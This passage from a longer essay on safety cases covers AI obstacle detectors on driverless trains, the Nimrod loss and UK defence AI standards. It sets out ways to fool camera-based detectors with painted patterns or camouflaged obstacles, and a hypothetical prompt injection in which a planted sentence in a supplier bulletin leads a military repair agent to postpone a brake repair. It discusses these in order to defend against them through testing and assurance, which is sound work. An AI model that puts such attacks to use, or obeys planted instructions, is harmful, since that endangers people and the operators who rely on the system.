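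A defender of the method can reply that the list should cover the ways the argument could fail, which may be few, rather than attack techniques. At the waterworks, an attacker who wants to shut down too many pumps through the agent has to find an order that the control unit does not check, tamper with the unit or exploit a mistake in its rules. These three defeaters apply however the attacker persuades the agent, so they also cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Where an author cannot complete the list in this way, Bloomfield and Rushby add a claim labelled "other doubts", which keeps the gap visible. Their standard requires someone to decide consciously about the remaining doubts, but it does not require certainty.

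This reply works for claims about what a system can do, because engineers can list the ways past a simple barrier. It does not work for the claim about new cyberattacks, because the damage happens on other people's computers, with no control unit between the model's answer and the harm. "Other doubts" may then be the largest item in the case, and neither adding up percentages nor counting defeaters can measure it. Whoever releases the model is accepting a risk of unknown size, and the safety case should record who that person is and when they must decide again.

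## Where rail approval breaks down for a driverless regional train

Under the railways' formal procedure for accepting risk, a company that wants to make a change lists the hazards, shows how it has controlled each one, and has an independent assessor check the work. Driverless metros have run for decades, but in tunnels or behind fences and platform doors, where little can get onto the track. A regional train passes level crossings and can encounter fallen trees or people taking short cuts across the line. Without a driver, the train needs a system that detects obstacles ahead, and conventional automation alone cannot do that.

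The German research project safe.trAIn built an example safety case for a regional train that uses machine learning to detect obstacles. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe the project's results in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. The case covers only certain functions, but the project based it on the requirements for certifying real trains, so it shows where those requirements don't suit machine learning.

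### Three ways to accept a risk

Three European standards govern most of the engineering. EN 50126 sets out the stages of a railway system's life, from first concept to disposal, and the safety work for each. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling and its safety case. EN 50716 covers software and discusses AI only in general terms, in an annex.

An EU regulation, 402/2013, sets the method for judging the risk of a change. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, explain how their employer, Deutsche Bahn, applies it. The company defines the system, identifies the hazards and enters them in a log. For each hazard that is more than trivial, it has to justify the remaining risk in at least one of three ways:

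- It follows a code of practice, meaning rules that the industry already accepts.
- It compares the system with a reference system that has proved safe in similar use.
- It makes an explicit estimate of the risk and shows that the result is tolerable.

Thomas and Conrad (2025) consider all three for obstacle detection in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, but none fits well.

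Railway staff are most comfortable with codes of practice. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight British drivers, route designers and union safety staff. Two route designers, asked how to assure a new line, said to follow the guidelines for earlier routes, which the industry updates after incidents. That works when the new line resembles the old ones. But machine-learning obstacle detectors have no such history, and Thomas and Conrad know of no accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry.

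Deutsche Bahn had the same trouble with a simpler machine, a robot that drives underneath trains and photographs them so that software can spot defects such as torn cables. The company and a research institute searched the standards for cars, medicine, aviation and rail, and found that each published standard covered only part of the problem. Deutsche Bahn applied EN 50716 to the robot's ordinary software by treating the robot as a train sensor located in the depot. It found no comparable standard for the AI model.

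### The disputed human driver

A driverless metro is a poor reference system for a driverless regional train because the metro runs on protected track. A human driver is the obvious alternative, but nobody agrees on how well drivers avoid obstacles.

One simple approach assumes that a driver makes about one error in 1,000 hours. Thomas and Conrad say that applying this rate to a detector sets a comparatively strict target. They also cite an analysis of railway accidents which found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. On that evidence, a fairly mediocre detector might do as well as a driver.

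The first figure counts only mistakes, while the second also reflects the limits of eyesight and brakes. Even a train whose detector saw every obstacle immediately would still hit some of them, because trains take so long to stop. A fair comparison would measure how often a driver sees an obstacle early enough for braking to help. A German working group is preparing a specification on drivers' performance, DIN SPEC 91516, which may help to settle this.

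Drivers also rely on knowledge of the route, which a comparison based only on spotting obstacles leaves out. Two of Hunter and colleagues' interviewees said that a driver has to know the positions of signals, level crossings and station approaches kilometres in advance, and that learning a route takes weeks or even months.

The choice of baseline also matters commercially. Thomas and Conrad point out that a weaker target would make the technology much easier to build, provided good data supported the target and the authorities and the public accepted it.

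### One missed obstacle in a hundred

The remaining option is to estimate the risk explicitly. Earlier German work, which Thomas and Conrad summarise, set targets for automated driving functions between SIL 1 and, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. safe.trAIn settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand. A "demand" is an occasion when there is an obstacle to detect, so the detector may miss one in a hundred.

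How strict this is depends on how often obstacles appear. If a train meets one every 100,000 hours, a detector with a 1% miss rate misses one every ten million hours, which is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the train meets one every 1,000 hours, the same detector only just reaches SIL 1. A detector that is good enough for a fenced line may therefore be unacceptable on one with many level crossings.

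The target looks testable. By the zero-failure bound, detecting 299 independent obstacles without a miss would support it with 95% confidence. But real obstacles are too rare to collect easily, so most would have to be staged or simulated.

An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, warn that statistical measures may overlook rare situations in which a system consistently performs badly. If people lying on the track made up half a per cent of all obstacles, a detector could miss every one of them and still meet the 1% target. An attacker who discovered this could use that kind of obstacle every time.

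### Checks that do not work on a neural network

Approval requires meeting a numerical target, and the software standards also require evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the program. Thomas and Conrad describe three problems with this second requirement, which researchers first identified in aviation.

Traceability breaks down because nobody can connect a requirement to the part of a neural network that fulfils it. In ordinary software, an assessor can find the lines of code that enforce the rule that a train must not move with its doors open. A network's behaviour comes from a huge number of values set during training, and no particular value means "person on the track".

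The coverage problem is how to tell when testing is complete. Assessors normally ask whether the tests have exercised every requirement and every part of the code. Training examples express most of a network's requirements only implicitly, so there is no list to check the tests against. Code coverage reveals almost nothing about the network, because it runs nearly the same calculations on every image, and a single random picture may exercise most of the program.

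Verification is difficult because people cannot review a neural network by reading it. Thomas and Conrad accept testing as support for some of the standards' objectives, but testing cannot fully replace that review.

One proposed remedy divides the train's operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to work in, into many small domains. One might be a person on straight track in light fog at dusk. Engineers can then check that the training data include each small domain and that the detector performs well in it. This helps restore traceability and gives testers a list of requirements to cover. However, it does not substitute for code coverage, and the list can become very long. Ten conditions with three settings each produce 59,049 combinations.

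It also does not deal with attacks. A detector might pass every test in clear daylight on straight track and still miss a person there whose jacket has a pattern designed to confuse it.

Thomas and Conrad expect these measures to bring a single machine-learning component to a basic level of integrity, or perhaps slightly higher. Most safety-critical uses require more, which has to come from the design of the whole system, for instance several different detectors that check one another.

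### From a list of concerns to evidence

safe.trAIn tried to fill the gap left by the standards with a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. A concern is a property of AI that may make a system less safe, such as biased data or poor robustness. The project started from published lists and arrived at 22 concerns for its train.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, demonstrate the method on one component, a track detector that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. One concern is inaccurate labels in the training images. If one person labels only the metal rails and another labels the whole track bed, the network learns a muddle. The method proceeds as follows:

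1. The team breaks the concern into goals. Here, there should be a sound labelling process, a measurement of how much label errors matter, and an automatic search for bad labels.
2. It turns each goal into verifiable requirements, which have yes-or-no answers. For example, labellers must pass a test on the guidelines, and a person must review at least a stated percentage of labels. The team also trains one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately spoiled ones, and the difference in their performance must stay below a set limit.
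3. It assigns each requirement to a stage of development and collects the evidence there. Label checks belong to data preparation, while tests in fog belong to the evaluation of the trained network.
4. If the evidence falls short, the team fixes the problem and measures again.

An assessor can read these requirements without being able to understand the network itself. Software can also produce much of the evidence automatically whenever developers retrain the network, so renewing the safety case for each version takes less work. An expert still needs to interpret some of the results.

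The limits are hard to choose. Schnitzer and colleagues leave them as symbols for a team of AI, safety and railway experts to fill in. Zeller and Schnitzer concede that it may be unclear how a concern about one component affects the safety of the whole train. For example, an expert can say that having 5% of labels wrong seems tolerable but be unable to estimate how many more people the train would hit.

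Schnitzer and colleagues state that the method does not estimate the probability that the system will cause harm. Even a perfect score on all 22 concerns would not show that the detector misses fewer than one obstacle in a hundred. The safety case has to connect the method's evidence to evidence about the probability of harm, and the method does not supply the argument for that connection.

### The four concerns that remained

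Zeller and Schnitzer identify a suitable way of producing evidence for 17 of the 22 concerns. They dismiss another, the possibility that the things to be detected will change, arguing that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. However, new kinds of vehicle do appear at level crossings. The project could not show that it had resolved the other four concerns.

| Concern | What the safety case would need | What was missing |
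|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Evidence that results on artificial images hold for real ones | The project had a theoretical argument but could not demonstrate it, and knew of nobody who had |
| Corner cases | A way to find rare, difficult situations, and a reliable alarm for scenes unlike the training data | The project had no sufficient method |
| Uncertainty | Evidence that developers have controlled it, and a reliable monitor in service | The project did not work on this |
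| Data drift | A monitor that notices at once when conditions or performance change | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them to the train |

The last two gaps may close with more work, but the first two are harder. The problem with synthetic data also weakens evidence that the project counted as adequate. Schnitzer and colleagues propose testing robustness on photographs altered to imitate bad weather, because real photographs of every kind of bad weather are scarce. A good result means little if real fog affects the network differently from the imitation.

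They suggest two checks. The network should perform about equally well on real and artificial images, and its internal activity should look similar for both. They added the second check because equal performance might only reflect the images chosen for the comparison. Both checks need real images of the situation in question, but developers use artificial images mainly where real ones are scarce.

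### How the attacker dropped out

Robustness is among the 17 concerns with a suitable method, but Schnitzer and colleagues' worked example covers only natural disturbances such as dust, rain and poor light. They put deliberate attacks under a separate goal, which requires an argument that resistance to them is "not relevant for the use case". The evidence is a document giving that argument, approved by a team of experts, and does not include any test attacks.

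The first of their two reasons is that the risk analysis rated the likelihood of anyone crafting such an attack as negligible. This seems reasonable, since a person who wants to wreck a train can put something heavy on the line, and even an attentive driver will often be unable to stop. Fooling the cameras as well would be extra work for little gain.

That reply covers only attackers who want a crash. Others may want to stop trains, and they could do so repeatedly with a printed pattern that the detector classifies as an obstacle, without leaving anything on the track. One of the safety goals Thomas and Conrad list is to avoid unjustified emergency braking.

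The second reason is that even academics question the benefit of testing and strengthening networks against attack. Schnitzer and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in which they broke a published defence. Carlini later helped break the twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. His work shows that networks are hard to defend, which makes it more important to know how easily an attacker could succeed.

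Schnitzer and colleagues record the exclusion openly and require people to approve it, so someone has knowingly accepted the residual doubt. But that judgement can go out of date, so the approval should name an event that reopens the question, such as the first known attempt to fool a train's cameras.

### Six channels that must all fail

safe.trAIn did not calculate how often its train would hit something. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, did so for a proposed driverless freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. The hazard they assess is that the system reports a clear line when there is an obstacle. They set the limit at one such failure per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, partly because a freight train carries few people.

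The design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other can use conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear line. Unless the equipment that compares the results is faulty, the train misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the two channels in a module fail independently, both miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. The train meets an obstacle, or has degraded camera images, about twice a day. With three independent modules, the hazard rate is:

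(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than the limit, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. With the same inputs, a single module would have a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 1,300 times worse than the limit. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its figures.) Almost all of the claimed safety therefore depends on the assumption that the channels fail independently.

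The two channels in a module have separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies. To compare their software, the researchers propose a program that finds which pixels each channel relied on for its decision, then a standard statistical test of whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, developers retrain the network. The researchers consider bad weather the only unavoidable shared cause of failure, and they expect at least one channel to detect it and stop the train.

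Channels can also fail together for a less obvious reason, which is that some obstacles are hard to see. Suppose that one obstacle in ten is grey, low and partly hidden, and that each channel misses 40% of these but none of the others. Each channel still misses 4% overall, the figure used in the assessment. Even if the channels use entirely different methods, all six will miss about one in 2,400 obstacles, which is 100,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures.

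The table applies Gleirscher and colleagues' figures to different assumptions about how failures are related.

| Assumption | Obstacles missed by all six channels | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six channels fail independently | 1 in 240 million | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 300 times better |
| One obstacle in ten is hard for every channel | 1 in 2,400 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 340 times worse |
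| The three modules always fail together | 1 in 625 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times worse |
| All six channels always fail together | 1 in 25 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 33,000 times worse |

The system stays within the limit only if all the channels fail together on no more than about one obstacle in 830,000. Showing this directly would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint failure. A statistical test on a few thousand images might detect strong dependence between the channels, but it cannot rule out a shared weakness that small. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates applies here too.

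The edition of the European standard EN 50129 that Gleirscher and colleagues used lets engineers rely on redundancy only against random hardware faults, not against design errors or imperfect training. They conclude that the standard alone cannot support certification of their detector, and turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for flaws left by training. Using UL 4600 makes their argument admissible without making the channels independent.

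### An attacker against all six

The assessment does not consider an attacker, and its calculations change completely when someone chooses the obstacle deliberately. All six channels use cameras pointed at the same stretch of track, so an attacker does not need a separate trick for each one. Covering an object with a tarpaulin the colour of the track bed makes it harder for every channel to detect.

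In the grey obstacle example, an attacker who always uses grey obstacles gets past all six channels about once in 240 attempts. If practice raises the chance of fooling each channel to 90%, the attacker gets past all six more than half the time, even if the channels fail independently. Redundancy gives strong protection only while each channel is fairly reliable, and the attacker is trying to make the channels less reliable.

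For a fleet of 100 trains running continuously, the limit allows one failure in about 11 years. A single successful attack in that time would use up the allowance, leaving none for accidental failures.

Redundancy also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the train with a false alarm. Any one of the six channels can trigger the brakes, so a pattern with an independent 20% chance of fooling each channel will stop the train 74% of the time. Requiring two channels to agree would reduce these false alarms, but the train would fail to detect more real obstacles.

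Adding different kinds of sensor protects the train better than adding more cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and Thomas and Conrad suggest checking results against maps and the train's position. Paint that fools a camera does not necessarily affect a radar, and an engineer can argue this from physics instead of inferring it from tests. The red team should still attack the complete system, because the software that combines the sensor readings may rely on the wrong one.

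A red-team test should record what each channel reported as well as whether the train stopped. If five channels miss an object and the sixth detects it, the train passes the test, but most of the evidence that the channels fail independently is lost. The safety case should then report the rate at which the red team caused joint failures, along with its attack budget, instead of a figure calculated by multiplying the channels' individual failure rates.

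### Between safety and security

Railway companies have specialists who deal with attackers, but they work under separate standards. IEC 62443 is the general standard for securing industrial control systems. *Towards the first railway cybersecurity international standard*, from the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, explains that a European specification, TS 50701, adapts IEC 62443 to railways, whose equipment is unusually mixed and spread out. TS 50701 is the basis for a new international standard, IEC 63452.

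IEC 63452 is meant to ensure that deliberate attacks cannot reduce a railway's reliability, availability, maintainability or safety, according to *Railway applications*, a notice from DIN, the German standards body. Such attacks would seem to include fooling an obstacle detector. But BSI, the British standards body, says the draft sets no safety requirements and does not constrain the safety case. The draft offers guidance on how security and safety relate and on coordinating work on the two. The target level of cyber risk is whatever the railway's duty holder tolerates, according to EVS (2025), Estonia's standards body.

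Safety and security teams can easily both leave out adversarial tests of an AI model. Suppose a pattern on a fence makes the detector overlook people standing nearby. A safety engineer may regard this as malicious and leave it to the security team, as the safe.trAIn example leaves it out of robustness testing. A security engineer who looks for intrusions will find none, because nobody has entered the network or altered any software. The camera is working correctly, and the pattern reaches it as ordinary light. An instruction hidden in a message to an agent that dispatches trains would likewise come through a permitted channel.

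The 2026 edition of EN 50129, one of rail's safety standards, does cover security. Even so, the safety and security teams may each meet their own standards without anyone testing whether the detector withstands deliberate deception. A safety case could close this gap by claiming explicitly that the detector withstands such deception up to a stated attack budget, and by naming the team that has to supply the evidence.

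Automation makes this division of work more dangerous. Jorge Aldegunde, who works for the assurance company DNV, is a member of the group drafting IEC 63452. In *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde* (Sherwood-Hale, 2026), he said that a cyberattack would cause far more severe disruption on a fully driverless line than on one with drivers. DNV is trying out the draft on a driverless monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros, in the Dominican Republic. Assessors who weigh severity as well as likelihood are less likely to dismiss an attack just because it seems improbable.

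IEC 63452 is late. In 2023 its drafters planned to publish it in July 2025, according to slides by Benoliel (2023). *Railway applications*, from Serbia's standards body ISS, records that it was approved on 7 November 2025 to go forward as a final draft. Germany then put its version out for public comment from 5 June to 5 August 2026, according to DIN's *Railway applications* (2026). Sherwood-Hale still described the standard as a draft in September, and iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* (2025) gives 15 February 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

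### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring the missing test. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including inputs designed to make a model err. It covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, whereas the rail standards separate safety from security.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not directly impose most of its high-risk requirements on AI that serves as a safety component in products under the EU's rail interoperability directive. It requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes future rules under that directive. The requirements will therefore probably apply to a train's obstacle detector only through later railway legislation. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes altogether.

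Equipment beside the railway is harder to classify. When Walter and Hegemann wrote in December 2024, there was no final agreement on whether Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot counted as high-risk. The company included the high-risk requirements in its hazard log anyway. Walter and Hegemann found that the Act gives engineers too little technical detail to meet those requirements, so the company still had to develop its own safety requirements.

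Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), acknowledges that cyber risks have implications for safety. In November 2025 it advertised for consultants to help write a Digital Safety Strategy (*Digital Safety Strategy and Strategic Risk Chapter Development*, 2025). The strategy is the first of six actions in ORR's AI plan for 2026 and 2027, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI*, published on 29 May 2026, ORR promised to clarify the safety risks of AI and its own expectations by the end of September.

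There was no clear sign by early December that the strategy had been published. It would be a natural place for ORR to say whether it expects adversarial tests of AI in a railway's safety case, its security work or both.

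## The Nimrod aircraft and British defence safety cases

The safe.trAIn project left attackers out of its safety case partly because an attack on a train's cameras seemed unlikely. Armed forces can't use that argument, since they expect enemies to attack their equipment. But the best-known failure of a British defence safety case, the one for the Nimrod aircraft, didn't involve an enemy.

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. All 14 service personnel on board died, the largest British military loss in a single incident since the Falklands War. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review of the loss, which was published in 2009. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he called it an accident waiting to happen,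 with deeper causes in organisation and management.

### A hazard left open

The pipe was part of a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The duct ran close to fuel pipes, and the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes it as a serious fire hazard in the original design.

The Nimrod's safety case dated from 2005, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The case listed the hazard that destroyed XV230, numbered H73. But BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both, and nobody had properly assessed it, according to Haddon-Cave in *Haddon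 Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, should have noticed gaps of that size, but the review found that it had signed off BAE Systems' work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*) and blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

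### Thirty years of safe flying

The people who worked on the case already believed that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the case therefore became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", in Haddon-Cave's words.

This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook evidence against it. Safety cases encourage this bias because their top claim is that the system is safe, and the author usually works for the company that wants to sell or operate it. The reader is supposed to start by assuming that the system is unsafe, but nobody involved with the Nimrod seems to have done so.

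Thirty years of safe flying was also weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose a dangerous duct would cause a fatal fire about once in 60 years of the fleet's flying. A fleet with that flaw would still have a 61% chance of getting through 30 years without such a fire, compared with 100% for a fleet without it, so a clean record is only about 1.6 times as likely with the safe design. The aircraft had also changed over those years. SPE notes that the ministry had repeatedly extended the ageing Nimrod's service and used it heavily in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while going through budget cuts and a major reorganisation.

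Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod safety case did record H73 as open, so the method exposed the gap and the people responsible failed to act on it. Without a safety case, there might have been no list of hazards to check. The Ministry of Defence gives further reasons for keeping safety cases, including that its staff change jobs often and a written record preserves the reasons for earlier decisions. It also points out that courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony, but an author thinking about a future court case has a reason to make the document reassuring.

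Haddon-Cave proposed reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. The review suggested calling them "Risk Cases" and making them short, proportionate and easy to understand, according to *The folly of 'paper safety'* by Risktec, a safety consultancy. Risktec adds that the military had used safety cases only since 2002 and that older industries had struggled with them too. It considers safety cases worthless unless safety is already part of engineering and operations.

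Defenders of safety cases are right that the Nimrod case failed because of how people wrote and checked it. But a large manufacturer, a government project team and a specialist adviser did that work, so their failure is hard to dismiss as a rare lapse. A shorter document with a new name would not have helped if they had still assumed the aircraft was safe. Someone needs the job of trying to prove the case wrong, which is the purpose of searching for defeaters.

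### What Defence Standard 00-056 requires

The Ministry of Defence kept both safety cases and the name. Its main rules for contractors are in *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), usually called Defence Standard 00-056. This edition, issue 8, changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall". A contractor has to follow the standard only if the contract includes it, and the two sides can agree to remove or alter requirements.

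The contractor has to produce a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Several of the detailed requirements address the kinds of mistake made on the Nimrod:

- The status of every hazard must be visible throughout the contract.
- The contractor's engineering work must be capable of detecting counter-evidence, which is evidence that could refute a safety claim.
- The evidence must be diverse, so that an error in one piece does not undermine the whole argument.
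- If evidence is missing, the safety case report must explain why the system should operate anyway and how to reduce the remaining risk.

The contractor writes the argument, but only an "accountable person" nominated by the ministry may decide that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The ministry can also appoint an independent safety auditor, but the standard does not require it to.

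These rules would have made H73 harder to overlook, but they might not have grounded the aircraft. A system can still operate with gaps in its evidence if the accountable person accepts the explanation for them, so the protection depends on that person reading the explanation critically.

The standard allows for cases where engineers cannot trace a requirement to the part of a machine-learning system that fulfils it, the problem that Thomas and Conrad found in rail. In those cases, it calls for another argument. When an autonomous system does something unexpected, the contractor has to work out whether the behaviour is part of the design or counter-evidence.

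### What JSP 936 adds about attackers

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets out rules specific to AI. It applies to systems as varied as target recognition, logistics planning and language models in human resources, but excludes low-risk uses of common office software. A covering note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply are supposed to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

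JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended ones. Its main requirements about attackers are a mixture of the two.

| What the team has to do | Status |
|---|---|
| Analyse reasonable security threats in the intended setting | Must |
| Analyse how an adversary could use misleading input to cause a wrong output | Must |
| Include hostile behaviour in the safety risk analysis | Should |
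| Reduce the openings available to an attacker | Should |
| Tell the risk owner about all remaining known vulnerabilities | Must |
| Show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside its operational design domain | Must |

The requirement to analyse misleading input covers both prompt injection and patterns painted to deceive a camera. On a railway, the safety and security teams can each leave painted patterns to the other.

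The team must define the AI's operational design domain (ODD) and test the AI across it, including at its boundaries. A team that buys a civilian robot must work out how military use differs from the conditions the robot was designed for, and test the AI for those differences. The team must also constrain the system's behaviour or reduce the risk in other ways. For an agent, one constraint would be a list of actions it can never take.

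An ODD is easier to define for a vehicle than for an agent that reads text. Engineers can list the weather and terrain a vehicle will operate in. They can list an agent's tools and the people who may send it messages, but not everything those people might write. A planted instruction may arrive in an ordinary message from an approved sender, well inside the ODD, where testing at the boundaries will not find it.

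JSP 936 requires as much confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI developed within the ministry. Suppliers must show that they are competent, and if they use someone else's software, they need "compelling arguments" that it does not undermine confidence in the result. This is difficult for a company that rents a model and knows little about how its developer trained it. CETaS (2024), a British research centre for technology and security, warned that outsourcing can reduce the government's oversight of how developers design and build AI.

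### Putting the rules into practice

Seventeen defence organisations, including the Army, Navy and RAF, have each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises their first annual statements. It says implementation is at a "formative stage" and that every statement identified a shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge. Turning the general policy into instructions for particular uses "remains an ongoing task". Suppliers vary in ability, and organisations want more consistent contract terms.

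The report concludes that governance matches the amount of AI in use, but the organisations assessed themselves, and the report gives no figures on how many systems anyone has tested against attackers. The senior officers do not test or certify systems, so their statements are better evidence about management than about whether a particular system is safe.

In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a more practical guide, the AI Practitioner's Handbook. Whittaker reports in *AI and Defence* that it sets out a step-by-step process for gathering evidence, from the start of a project to monitoring in service, and treats assurance as a continuing cycle. It also includes templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and describes system cards, which cover the risks and setting of the whole system. The distinction matters for an agent because its risks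 depend on its tools as well as its model. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

Since April 2026, UK defence software and AI have gone through a three-month procurement route, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). A month of adversarial testing takes up a third of that time, whereas it would be a minor delay in a six-year programme. Qualified staff are already scarce, so teams will be tempted to shorten the testing.

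### Whether an attack counts as a safety hazard

Suppose the Army uses an agent to decide which vehicles to repair first, based on fault reports and suppliers' technical bulletins. A foreign intelligence service plants a sentence in one of the bulletins. The agent reads it and postpones a brake repair, and a soldier dies when the vehicle fails to stop.

Defence Standard 00-056 defines an accident as an event that causes "unintended harm". The sensible reading is harm that the people operating the system did not intend. The standard supports this reading by requiring the contractor to consider cyber security wherever "intentional or unintentional unauthorised electronic interactions" might contribute to a hazard. A contractor who read the definition strictly could call the death sabotage and leave it out of the safety case, because the intelligence service intended the harm.

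That wording clearly covers someone who breaks into the depot's network. It is less clear whether it covers the bulletin, because the supplier had permission to send it and the agent had permission to read it. A contractor would do better to rely on the broader requirements to identify hazards from "all credible causes" and to consider the undesired effects of normal functions, which for this agent include reading bulletins.

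JSP 936 resolves most of the doubt. It requires hazard analysis to include security hazards and security analysis to include misleading input. But it instructs the ministry's own staff, so a contractor has to follow the same rules only if the project team puts them in the contract. The team should therefore state in the contract that the safety case has to cover harm caused by deliberately misleading input, even if the input arrives through a permitted channel.

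The standard also covers only risk to people. If the planted sentence sent spare tyres to the wrong depot, the safety case would not have to cover it unless the shortage put someone in danger, even though the shortage might help an enemy as much as a crash would.

### How much adversarial testing is enough

Neither document states how skilled the testers must be, how many attempts they should make or what attack success rate is acceptable. Under JSP 936, teams should consider "reasonable" threats and have confidence "commensurate" with the risk.

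A single figure would not suit every project, because the same directive covers both personnel software and weapons, and a fixed attack budget would quickly become too small as attackers' models improved. But without any figure, each project chooses which attacker to assume, and a project short of time has an incentive to choose a weak one.

Under the standard, contractors estimate how likely each hazardous failure is, and can use words where numbers are impractical. An engineer can reasonably call a brake failure "unlikely" from past failures, but has no such basis for an attack that nobody has tried yet. A rating of "unlikely" should therefore never be a reason to skip testing for such an attack.

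JSP 936 also allows a team to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This argument is useful for ordinary mistakes, but for attacks the comparison has to allow for scale. A sentence that deceives one human planner may not deceive the next, who might telephone the supplier to check. If every depot uses the same agent, a sentence that deceives it at one depot may deceive it at all of them on the same day.

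The standard's requirement about counter-evidence is more helpful. Engineering work that is "capable of detecting counter-evidence" must include attacks that would succeed against a weak system. An auditor could check this by asking the contractor to run the same attacks on an undefended copy of the agent. If the attacks also failed on that copy, the contractor would not have met the requirement.

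The contract can set the remaining requirements. For the repair agent, it might require testing by attackers who know the defence, use the strongest model available and have at least 300 practice attempts per bulletin. It might also set the maximum number of postponed brake repairs the ministry will accept. A foreign state could spend much more on an attack, so the accountable person would still have to accept some doubt.

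### Who may see the test results

A record of successful attacks on a military agent also shows how to attack it, so the ministry has good reason to restrict who sees the record. But people cannot judge a safety case without seeing its evidence.

JSP 936 deals with part of this problem. A model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and possibly a higher one if the combined data reveal more than the separate pieces. The risk owner must be told about all remaining known vulnerabilities. JSP 936 has no specific rule about adversarial test results, or about how much of them to share with the system's users or the model's supplier.

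Under Defence Standard 00-056, an independent safety auditor gets "reasonable access" to the safety information. If restrictions are unavoidable, the contractor must tell the ministry early, and the parties are expected to find a solution such as a non-disclosure agreement. The standard does not specify what happens if they can't find one. An auditor who has not seen the attack records could write a favourable report on the rest of the safety case, and a later reader might assume that the report covered the whole case.

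The simplest remedy is to use auditors with the necessary security clearance and have them list any evidence they did not see. People with less access could receive a summary that gives the attack budget and success rate but omits the wording of the attacks. A commander could then judge how far to rely on the repair agent without learning how to deceive it. Auditors also need to read the evidence available to them, which QinetiQ failed to do with BAE Systems' reports.

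Deciding whether to tell the model's supplier about an attack is harder. The supplier may be the only company able to fix the weakness, but its staff may be foreign citizens without clearance. If the ministry keeps the attack secret, the weakness remains in its own agent and in every civilian system that uses the model, but sharing the attack means more people know how to carry it out. Neither document explains how to make that choice.

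### When an update needs a new safety case

Defence Standard 00-056 requires the contractor to review and update the safety case to keep it valid, and to update the hazard analysis for all changes, planned or not. In principle, documents should change as soon as the system does. Under the standard, people will have to judge which changes matter because updating documents costs money, and fast development needs more careful control of changes. The standard sets no threshold for when a revision becomes a new case.

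JSP 936 is more specific about tests. After an update to the AI, the team must check both old and new behaviour to make sure the AI has not lost any abilities. If the surrounding system changes substantially, for instance with a new operating system, the team must show again that the AI performs satisfactorily.

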